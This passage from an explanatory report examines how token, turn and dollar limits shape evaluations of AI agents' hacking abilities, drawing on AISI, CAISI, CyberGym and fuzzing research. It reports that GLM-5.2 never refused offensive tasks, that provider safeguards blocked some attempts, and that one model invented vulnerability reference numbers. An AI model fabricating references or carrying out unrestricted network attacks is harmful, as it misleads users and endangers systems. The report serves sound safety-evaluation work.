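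The estimated gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the test. On the short tasks at 2.5 million tokens, GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four months. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from the progress curves whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

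### Cooling Tower and Doing Life

The Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Opus 5 did not solve Cooling Tower, despite its higher score on The Last Ones. Its best attempts captured three of the five flags. On average, it made less progress than Mythos Preview but more than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, according to the AISI findings in Anthropic's card. All four models had 100 million tokens per attempt. A model's success rate on one range therefore does not reliably predict how it will do on another with the same budget.

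A newer range, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but adds some basic protection. Every machine runs anti-virus software, older, less secure network protocols are disabled, and machines sign their traffic so intruders can't alter it in transit. No model had completed it by July 2026. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, and Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview had each reached step 21.

Opus 5 ranked first by best attempt but third by average steps completed, behind both Mythos models. Its best attempt was one step short of full completion, so a larger budget or more attempts might have let it finish. None of the ranges has active defenders.

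### CAISI's limits: from 100 messages to weighted tokens

The US and UK institutes originally limited messages. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The US institute ran the 40 Cybench tasks, with ten attempts at each, and ended an attempt once the model had written 100 messages without submitting the flag. Each message contained one tool call, so the limit equals 100 turns. Each shell command could run for up to 180 seconds.

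o1 solved an average of 34.5% of the tasks per attempt and solved 45% at least once in ten attempts. The best of the four older models averaged 29.8% and solved 35% at least once.

In the Stanford tests, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks there and averaged 26.2% in the US tests, while o1-preview's score rose from 10% to 25.8%. In the US tests, both models solved two tasks above the 11-minute mark on all ten attempts. The fastest human team had taken 20 minutes on the first, a reverse-engineering task called Crushing, and 32 minutes on the second, a web task called back-to-the-past.

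Ten successes in ten attempts rule out luck as the reason for this change. The models were able to solve tasks with first solve times above 11 minutes, and something in the original test had prevented it. The longer turn limit is a likely cause, but US AISI and UK AISI also used a different scaffold, added tools and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. Even with the longer limit, none of the five models, including o1, solved any of the 16 tasks with a first solve time above 75 minutes.

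US AISI plotted success against the number of messages. The older models' success levelled off, while o1 was still solving additional tasks as it approached the message cap. US AISI and UK AISI noted that they had spent far less than a human would have cost, so the results could understate what the models can do. They also called for a more systematic way of choosing the length and number of attempts. For UK AISI's own 47 tasks, they reported success over ten attempts but gave no message limit.

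CAISI's 2025 evaluations of Chinese models give less detail about budgets alongside the scores. In September, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models and found the best US model solved over 20% more of the cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 40% of Cybench and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI states no budget with the December scores and refers readers to the methods section of its full DeepSeek report.

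By 2026 CAISI was setting budgets in "weighted tokens". The unit goes back to the 2025 DeepSeek report, and an appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the weights:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Unique input counts each piece of text once, however often the scaffold sends it again. A token of new input therefore counts as 0.25 weighted tokens the first time the model reads it (0.23 + 0.02) and 0.02 each time after that. These weights resemble real prices. For GPT-5.4 mini, CAISI lists new input at 17% of the output price and cached input at 1.7%. A budget in weighted tokens is similar to a cost cap that applies the same price list to every model.

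CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens for each task in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark of 285 difficult CTF tasks. This budget would allow the earlier example agent, whose history grows by 1,000 tokens per turn, more turns than AISI's 2.5 million ordinary tokens. If the agent writes 500 of those 1,000 tokens itself, it reaches AISI's cap after about 69 turns, having used only about 100,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's budget would last for about 280 turns and 40 million ordinary tokens, provided that the context window could hold the history.

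The difference shrinks for a model that reasons at length. If the agent writes 5,000 tokens per turn and the extra reasoning does not stay in its history, AISI's cap allows 64 turns and CAISI's allows 148, which would bring CAISI's total to about 12 million ordinary tokens. In both examples, CAISI's budget lies between AISI's budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the tasks, Mythos Preview 65.6%, Opus 4.8 48.4% and GLM-5.2 39.3%. CAISI used the same budgets and the same simple agent for all models. Across its cyber benchmarks, it rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6. AISI had also found Opus 4.6 to be the closest match to GLM-5.2 on the short tasks, though its budgets and tasks differed from CAISI's.

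For ExploitBench, CAISI kept the benchmark's limit of 300 model messages per task and turned on the option that prompts a model to continue when it stops early. To measure refusals, CAISI counted how many of the 300 messages each public model completed on ten of the tasks before the model or its safeguards began to block the work, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the exercise that included Model E, was also the joint work of several national institutes.

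In July 2026 the UK and US institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On the range The Last Ones, they used AISI's "standard 100M token limit" (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. UK AISI and CAISI add that four unnamed, publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

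Kimi K3 completed the range once, which led the institutes to conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access and told it to attack. That conclusion depended on the number of attempts as well as the token budget. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, five attempts of the same length would all fail 59% of the time, and ten would all fail 35% of the time.

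## Why evaluators chose these limits

Few evaluators explain why they stop an attempt at 100 turns, 200,000 tokens or $3. Those who do usually cite cost. For other limits, the evaluators give no reason, but the design of the test suggests one.

### Reasons that evaluators state

Cost is the stated reason for *CTFusion*'s $3 cap and for switching off reasoning in most of the CyberGym tests. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tests whether models can still solve Cybench and InterCode-CTF tasks after changes to the code that leave its behaviour the same. Each run stops at 200,000 tokens, partly for practicality and partly because solving the original tasks took far fewer tokens in an initial experiment. That experiment is a reasonable guide for tasks that models can already solve, but it would be a poor guide for harder ones, because successful runs can't show how many tokens an unsolved task needs.

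A cap saves money mostly on failed runs. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint exercise by several national institutes, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. Failures also typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successes. If the long failures were never going to succeed, stopping them early doesn't lower the measured success rate.

Providers also limit how much a customer can send to a model per minute. Wang, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for most of their other CyberGym experiments, rather than the higher-scoring Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because GPT-4.1 had a much higher rate limit. A full run of CyberGym can take up to 150,700 turns (1,507 tasks with 100 turns each), so a low rate limit could delay it considerably. The rate limit explains the choice of model rather than the turn cap. As a result, however, the 2025 chart of when successes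 occurred, which helps in judging whether 100 turns are enough, describes GPT-4.1, the second-best model.

Evaluators also cite comparability. AISI writes that caps keep tests "affordable and comparable". CyberGym's $2 target allowed a roughly equal comparison of its four agents, because they all used GPT-4.1 at the same token prices. AISI set its 2.5-million-token cap for comparability too, and the cap also keeps scores far enough below 100% to estimate time horizons.

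Evaluators set some limits because of the model's context window. Turtayev and colleagues cut command outputs to 3,500 characters because about 10% of them were too long for the model's context window. CyberGym's agents had the same problem when they printed very large files or listed everything in a directory. By 2026 evaluators could use compaction to work around the context window.

Evaluators also inherit limits from existing software. *Capture the Flags* kept the default settings of Inspect's versions of InterCode-CTF and Cybench, which allow three flag submissions per run. The defaults also limit InterCode-CTF runs to 50 messages but set no message limit for Cybench. Wang, Shi and colleagues kept the published settings of each agent they tested, apart from the budget, so Cybench's agent kept its tight token caps even in CyberGym's large codebases. Keeping the defaults makes a test easier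 to compare with earlier ones, but it also preserves limits chosen for different tasks and older models.

The last reason evaluators give is that agents soon stop making progress. According to AISI, evaluators who set a cap implicitly assume that a larger budget would not change the result much, and this was usually true until late 2025. Many models stopped making progress early because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from errors or planned poorly over long tasks.

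The joint exercise supports this for two open-weight models, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* calls Model E and Model F. Both reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Model E issued exactly the same command at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%. A larger budget would not have helped in one run, where Model E announced that it was giving up, failed to end the attempt, and announced the same thing again on the next turn.

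*CTFExplorer* (2026), a benchmark in which agents face several web targets at once, also found no steady gain from larger budgets. But the researchers raised the number of agents allowed along with the budget, and extra agents often pursued bad leads, so the result is weaker evidence of what one agent could do with more tokens. AISI has since found that newer models do benefit from much larger budgets, which makes this reason for limiting budgets less convincing.

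### Reasons inferred from the design

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they limited Cybench's agent to 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per call. They probably chose these limits because one of their eight models, Llama 3 70B, had a context window of 8,192 tokens, just enough for the combined 8,000. If so, the smallest context window determined the limits for all the models except o1-preview.

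CTFusion capped spending to control costs, but its $3 limit also looks inherited. One of its two agents comes from *D-CIPHER* (2025), which lists a budget of $3 per task without giving a reason. The limit may have affected CTFusion's comparison of the two agents. Running out of budget was one of the most common ways to fail, and it happened more often to EnIGMA, which explores more, than to D-CIPHER. EnIGMA still solved more of the NYU tasks (16.3% vs. 12.6%), so a higher cap might have widened its lead.

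Unstable test environments give evaluators a reason to keep attempts short, although none of them cites instability as the reason for a particular cap. AISI writes that environments "will need to support stable, long-running agent sessions", which suggests that many do not yet. In the joint exercise, a keyword search of the InterCode-CTF records found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong filename, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. *CTFusion* lists stalled runs among its most common failures.

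The longer an attempt runs, the more likely the test machine is to fail during it. If a machine had a 2% chance of failing in any given hour, about 96% of two-hour attempts would finish without a failure, but only about 45% of 40-hour attempts would. An evaluator who extends the time limit without fixing the machines may partly be measuring the machines' reliability.

AISI may also have had a practical reason for cutting its attempts per task from ten to five for newer models. In the joint exercise, whose cybersecurity part AISI led, the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. That finding would justify the cut, but AISI does not give it as the reason.

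### What a whole evaluation costs

The cost of an evaluation is the number of tasks times the number of attempts per task times the average cost of an attempt. The figures below are illustrative, calculated from published task counts and prices rather than taken from the evaluators' own accounts.

| Evaluation of one model | Tasks | Attempts per task | Cost per attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
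| CyberGym at its original budget | 1,507 | 1 | $2 | $3,014 |
| CyberGym with a larger budget and 30 attempts | 1,507 | 30 | $10 | $452,100 |
| AISI's CTF suite | 71 | 5 | $10 | $3,550 |
| ExploitBench with Mythos Preview | 41 | 3 | $204 | $25,092 |

The second CyberGym total is 150 times the first because it covers 30 times as many attempts, each with 5 times the budget. An evaluator with limited money can therefore afford longer attempts much more easily than many repeats.

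The $10 for AISI's suite is the average at its 50-million-token limit. AISI reports that no attempt cost as much as $60, and at that price the whole suite would cost about $21,300. It concludes that the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats rather than from single runs. At Irregular, attempts of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

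A few thousand dollars per model may be a large expense for a university group comparing ten models, but it is a small one for an AI company. Cost can explain why the Stanford researchers capped their agent so tightly in 2024, but it doesn't explain a tight cap well in a developer's own tests on a few dozen tasks.

### The fuzzing standard

Researchers who study fuzzers, the random-input tools that found CyberGym's flaws, faced the same choice of limits earlier. According to Wang, Shi and colleagues, they recommend 30 runs of 24 hours each.

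In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers and spent more than 50,000 processor-hours testing two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast. They showed that short runs can be misleading about which fuzzer performs better. On a program called nm, AFLFast had found a median of 4 crashing inputs after six hours, while AFL had found none. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant.

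A single run can also mislead. In another test on nm, one AFL run found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Klees and colleagues also found that most papers gave no reason for their time limit. Several reported five-hour runs on the same benchmark, possibly because its creators had used that length.

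The figure of 30 runs is less firm than the CyberGym paper suggests. Klees and colleagues asked for a "sufficient" number of runs and used 30 themselves, as Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 later papers and found that 56% ran at least one experiment for 24 hours, but 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. They recommend ten or more runs.

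A comparison based on very few runs can be useless. If two equally good fuzzers each run three times, every run of one will beat every run of the other in 2 of the 20 possible orderings, a 10% chance. That is the most extreme result possible, and it still misses the usual 5% threshold, so no result from three runs each can be significant on the standard test. The same holds for two agents with three attempts each at a single task.

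More recent work suggests that no one combination of run length and number of runs suits every target. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that 5 runs gave much the same conclusions as 20, but that even 47 hours were not enough to separate the fuzzers on one program. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) measured how often an evaluator could tell which of two fuzzers was more consistent. With about 120 hours of testing per fuzzer, longer runs helped more than extra repeats. The evaluator could tell in 33% of comparisons with 20 runs of 6 hours, 49% with 10 runs of 12 hours, and 55% with 5 runs of 23 hours.

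Long fuzzing runs are affordable because fuzzers need only ordinary processors. The experiments in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) took over 284,000 processor-hours, and the default was 30 runs of 24 hours. Thirty such runs on one core take 720 hours in total, which would cost $36 at an assumed price of 5 cents per hour.

An agent would cost far more. At the pace of the models in the original ExploitGym tests, it would make roughly 3,000 to 7,800 calls in 24 hours. If each call used 68,000 tokens, as in the earlier example with compaction, the run would cost about $175 to $450 at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus on cyber ranges. Thirty such runs on a single program would cost roughly $5,000 to $13,500.

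CyberGym mainly asks agents to reproduce known flaws instead of finding new ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues explained that following the standard for testing whether agents can find new flaws could be "prohibitively expensive". Finding new flaws is open-ended and depends heavily on chance, so a fair test needs many long runs, whereas reproducing a known flaw has a clear end.

In a side experiment, the researchers tested vulnerability discovery by running GPT-4.1 on 1,748 programs from 431 projects. The model caused 16 crashes, which led to 8 distinct vulnerabilities. The full standard of thirty 24-hour runs on each program would have cost about $9 million even at the lower estimate, so the researchers seem right that it was too expensive. But that cost does not rule out 300 turns or three attempts.

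### The argument over a fixed, modest cap

The usual argument for a fixed cap is that it makes results comparable. If each evaluator chose a different budget, readers could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a larger budget. But a common budget can be large. Klees and colleagues point out that evaluators can read results for shorter times off a long run, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets within a large shared range. Evaluators who raise a cap can therefore usually still report the result at the old one.

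The second argument for a modest cap is that long runs are expensive. A university group might find $3,000 to check a company's claims about its model, but probably not $452,100. If large budgets became the norm, fewer outsiders could run such checks.

Evaluators can partly offset the cost of a higher limit by testing fewer tasks. Running CyberGym's 300-task subset at $10 per attempt costs $3,000, about the same as running the full benchmark at $2. But with fewer tasks, the 95% margin of error for a success rate near 10% grows from about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Evaluators can also run every task at $2, then let a random sample of 100 unfinished attempts continue until each has cost $10. This would add at most about $800 and give a rough estimate of how many more tasks the model would solve with the higher limit.

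McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at low budgets show what less-resourced attackers could do, and results at high budgets show what well-resourced ones could do. More attackers could afford to use a model that can build an exploit for $2 than one that needs $1,000.

However, a cap in tokens or turns represents such an attacker poorly, because token prices differ widely between models. At the cyber-range prices given earlier, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2 with Opus and 3 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $2 could buy well over 100 million tokens from DeepSeek. A test of what people with little money can do therefore needs a cap in dollars.

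The main objection to a modest cap is that it hides what the model can do under a higher one. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing under such a cap to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it across a threshold for dangerous capability.

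Even 50 million tokens may not show the most a model can do, but a higher lower bound on its capability is still more useful to someone deciding what safeguards it needs. A modest cap is sensible for a university comparing scaffolds or an institute tracking a trend. It is hard to defend as the only budget when a company or government uses the result to conclude that a model is not dangerous, especially since running a suite like AISI's at 50 million tokens costs only a few thousand dollars per model.

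## What happens to scores when the limits are raised

Recent models solve more hacking tasks when evaluators let them work longer, and they gain more from higher limits than older models did. The gains are large on AISI's CTF tasks and cyber ranges. On some other tasks, much higher limits add almost nothing, so a failure at the limit does not by itself show that the limit caused the failure.

### The AISI and Irregular experiment

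In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported results from tests in which each ran part of its private task collection with unusually high limits. They tested models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and used a similar technique.

Success rates kept rising as budgets grew, and rose most for the newer models. AISI concluded that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times the token budgets common in the field. About 8% of its tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71.

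AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If B is the budget and b is the gain per doubling, the success rate is

S(B) ≈ a + b log₂ B,

where a sets the overall level. Suppose a model gains 5 points per doubling and succeeds 30% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. Fifty million tokens is 4.3 doublings more, so its success rate there would be about 52%. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The rule can't hold forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and it only describes the range that AISI tested.

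AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Scores from the new setup differ from older published scores in both compaction and budget, so comparing them mixes the effects of the two. But the rise in scores between 10 and 50 million tokens occurred within the same attempts, using the same scaffold, so a change of scaffold can't explain it.

AISI also made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, so a rerun would probably produce a somewhat different list of late-solved tasks, even if the overall pattern stayed the same.

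### Ten models, all still improving at 50 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues extended the analysis in June 2026, using cyber results that AISI had already collected. Their paper therefore adds detail to the March findings but does not independently confirm them. It covers 71 CTF tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026), with five attempts per task. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

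The test for "still improving" is easy to pass. Its threshold is 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts, so two successes after 25 million tokens are enough to pass. The result means that every model had some late successes, though not necessarily many.

The differences between models are more informative. Newer models had higher success rates at 50 million tokens and also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues split this progress into three parts:

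- **Reach.** They count a task as within a model's reach if it succeeds in at least two of the five attempts. On a task of average difficulty, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely to do so than the oldest.
- **Reliability.** On tasks within reach, the newest model's success rate was about 22 points higher.
- **Efficiency.** The newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens per solution as the oldest. On the 27 tasks within reach of all ten models, it used about 40% as many.

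These are estimates from fitted trends rather than direct comparisons of two models. Newer models need fewer tokens for tasks that earlier models could already solve, so a fixed cap limits them less on those tasks. But it can cut off attempts at harder tasks that models have only just become able to solve.

On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off. With five attempts at 32 steps each, one extra step in any attempt would have counted as improvement, so neither model can have completed another step after 50 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because it got stuck early in the attack. Mythos Preview probably did so because it was already near the top of the scale, where any attempt that had finished all 32 steps could not score higher.

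In its own paper on the cyber ranges, AISI found no plateau in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved their progress by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens. A 59% gain would take it to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later gave for the model. Mythos Preview was not among the seven, which partly explains why McFadyen and colleagues found a plateau and AISI did not.

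### Whether the feedback inflates the results

In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and could keep trying if it had not. An agent without this feedback might stop at a wrong answer, so a large budget would help it less.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on their other benchmarks. On the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, repeated submissions raised scores by 12 points with feedback and 8 without it, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether models eventually succeeded.

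Hacking tasks are closer to TerminalBench, because the agent can usually see for itself whether an attack has worked. A flag has a recognisable format, and the agent can test a stolen password by trying to log in. The feedback in AISI's tests therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the gains. Feedback would matter more in tasks where the agent must judge whether something it found is really a flaw.

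### Longer time horizons and a faster trend

A larger token budget also lengthens a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI put the horizon of the most capable models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. To estimate the horizon at each budget, AISI counted a success as a failure if it took more tokens than the budget allowed.

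The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two frontier estimates. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure is extrapolated from shorter ones.

AISI also examined how many tokens tasks of different lengths require. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 METR software tasks, it took the cheapest successful attempt by any model. If h is the time a human expert needs, the number of tokens T follows a power law,

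T ∝ h^α,

with α between about 0.7 and 1.0. When α is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. When α is 0.7, it needs 1.6 times as many. Taking the cheapest success removes much of the waste from false starts, so the pattern suggests that longer tasks need more tokens because they involve more work.

AISI's round figures (thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour, billions for a week) rise faster than the fitted exponent implies. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 implies 60 times as many tokens, but AISI's figures increase about 1,000 times. They are best read as loose orders of magnitude. The fitted exponent may also be too low, because the fit includes only successes and so leaves out any task that needs more tokens than the evaluator allowed.

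The power law can be used to test how much of the failure on long tasks comes from the budget. If tokens were the only obstacle, 20 times as many would lengthen the horizon 20-fold with an exponent of 1, and about 72-fold with an exponent of 0.7. The measured increases were sevenfold for the best models and sixfold for the other one. A shortage of very long tasks might hold down the figure for the best models, but not for the other model, whose horizon reaches only 4 hours. The cap was therefore one obstacle among several. With 50 million tokens, the models still failed at many long tasks for which, according to the power law, they had enough tokens.

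Lyptus Research found a similar effect, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Because of that success rate, these horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's, but here too the horizon grew less than the budget did (3.4 times as long with five times the tokens).

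Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so progress also appears faster at larger budgets. For models released in the year before the July analysis, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller.

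Both are far shorter than AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, also at 2.5 million tokens. That estimate covered the period since late 2024 and came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so most of the difference from the July figures comes from the choice of models and dates, not the token budget. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

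### Tasks on which a larger budget adds little

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 132 business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in an application's own rules. One let an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator's account because the program checked the wrong person's permissions. Agents had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 23% of the time.

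The researchers then retested ten flaws that all six of their original models had missed, raising the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and adding two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of 160 attempts, 8 succeeded. Five of those finished within the old limits, so a fresh attempt or a newer model was enough. The other three needed the higher limits. The providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including all 20 by Astra, so those three successes were about 2% of the 139 usable attempts.

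These cases were selected as the hardest, so a random sample of failures might have improved more with extra time. The records of the attempts show why more time helped little here. Kimi K2.6 spent 159 turns on one application, guessing at old vulnerabilities and inventing reference numbers for them. In the administrator example, the application returns the same success message for the forbidden request as for a permitted one, so the agent gets no sign that it has found a flaw. These results fit AISI's suggestion that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work.

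*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, raised the time limit for Mythos 5 from 2 hours per task to 16. In the benchmark's first tier, successes rose from 42 to 47 of 49. The researchers conclude that the extra time let the model build and run its attacks but did not give it new ability to analyse the schemes. Many of the other gains came on ciphers weakened by removing some rounds of scrambling. The model also broke nine more full-strength schemes in the second tier, mostly by exploiting programming mistakes rather than weaknesses in the encryption. Some of the remaining failures were sound attacks that needed more computing time than 16 hours allowed, so a faster computer would help as much as a longer limit.

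Raising a limit can help the same model less on defensive work than on attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on Cybench and on questions about security logs from a simulated company. On Cybench, raising the spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted its success rate from 76% to 86%. On the log questions, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 in a separate run raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A 250-message limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because the share of attempts that reached it rose from 9% to 15%.

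The gain also depends on the starting score. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19 points from the same increase to $2.10, but GPT-5.5 gained under 3 because it already solved 91.5% of the tasks for less than $0.80 each.

The scores of some older models levelled off early. The success rates of the two open-weight models in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens.

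A comparison of different models can't show what a larger budget would do for any one of them. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) ran ten models on ten CTF challenges and found that models that used more tokens did not reliably do better. Average use ranged from 8.8 million tokens per run for Grok Code Fast 1 to 58.1 million for MiMo-V2 Flash, and the best performer, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, used fewer than several weaker models. But a weak model may use many tokens because it keeps failing, and the best performer might still have solved more with a larger budget.

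Together, the results support the claim that caps hide ability, but only for recent models on tasks where they can test their own progress. For example, GPT-5.5 failed one of AISI's longest tasks under a cap, then succeeded on every attempt once AISI removed it. Caps do not explain every failed attempt that ends at a limit.

### Cost per success

An evaluator who raises a limit pays for longer failures as well as for extra successes. Irregular proposed a measure that takes both into account, the cost per success:

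cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

Suppose, for example, that an agent makes 20 attempts at a hard task, at $1 per million tokens. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the token cap. Given a high enough cap, seven attempts succeed, after 4, 7, 8, 9, 17, 19 and 45 million tokens, and the other 13 never do.

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
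|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 0 | $50 | – |
| 5 million | 1 | $99 | $99 |
| 10 million | 4 | $188 | $47 |
| 20 million | 6 | $344 | $57 |
| 50 million | 7 | $759 | $108 |

At 10 million tokens, for instance, the four successes cost $4 + $7 + $8 + $9 = $28 and the 16 failures cost $160. Raising the cap first lowers the cost per success, because fewer attempts end too soon, and then increases it, because more money is spent on attempts that have gone wrong. AISI found the same pattern when it plotted the cost per success on sets of difficult tasks, using its own results and Irregular's.

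The general formula follows from the cumulative success curve S(t), the share of attempts that have succeeded within t tokens. An attempt is still running at t only if it has not yet succeeded, so the average number of tokens used under a cap B is the area above the curve. With a price of c per token,

cost per success = c ∫₀ᴮ (1 − S(t)) dt / S(B).

The average cost per success falls as long as each additional success costs less than the current average. In the example, raising the cap from 10 to 20 million tokens adds two successes for $156, or $78 each. That is above the previous average of $47, so the average rises.

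DeepSeek V4 Flash's Cybench results show the same effect with real prices. *Beyond Success Rate* reports $1.03 per solved task with the $0.80 cap and $1.45 with the $2.10 cap. These figures appear to divide the cost of three rounds of attempts by the average number of tasks solved in one round, because DeepSeek V4 Pro's run cost $64.58, more than twice what a single round of 39 attempts could cost under its $0.75 cap. Dividing by the successes across all three rounds instead gives about $0.34 and $0.48. Raising the cap produced 12 more successes for an extra $18.45, or about $1.54 each, which is over four times the average cost of a success under the lower cap.

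AISI suggests setting the budget at the point where cost per success is lowest, which it says can "maximise capability estimation without overspending". In the example table, that point is a cap of 10 million tokens, where the success rate is 20%, but the rate rises to 35% with 50 million. The smaller budget is the most economical way to obtain solutions, but it doesn't reveal the most ability, because an evaluator who stopped there would miss three of the seven successes.

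The cap with the lowest cost per success is also hard to identify from a few attempts. With 4 successes in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 6% to 44%, which puts the cost per success between roughly $20 and $165. If one of the failed attempts had succeeded at 15 million tokens, the cost per success at a cap of 20 million would have fallen to $48, close to the $47 at a cap of 10 million.

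### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can also split the same budget across several fresh attempts. In the example, 50 million tokens allows one attempt with a 35% chance of success, or five attempts of 10 million tokens with a 20% chance each. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the five succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten attempts of 5 million tokens, the chance of at least one success is 40%, and with twenty of 2.5 million it is zero. Five attempts give the best result here because each is long enough to finish the task but stops before wasting many tokens on a bad approach.

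That advantage depends on the task. If a task could not be solved within 15 million tokens, all five attempts would fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones only on benchmarks outside cybersecurity. At the full token limit, ten short attempts beat one long one by 6 points on TerminalBench and by 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro's software tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can answer a question in a few thousand tokens, the advantage was 19 points.

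Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, but the test used only 12 problems. This fits AISI's view that recent models recover better from mistakes, since a model that can abandon a bad approach by itself benefits less from being restarted.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Princeton University, examined how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small amount of computing power and no outside help. The team used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and varied the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the number of turns from 10 to 30. More attempts and more turns both raised success rates on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, but each increase added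 less than the one before. Longer attempts often failed because the agent repeated the same command, and some filled the context window because the scaffold had no way to shorten the history.

The researchers also tried three ways of improving the agent itself:

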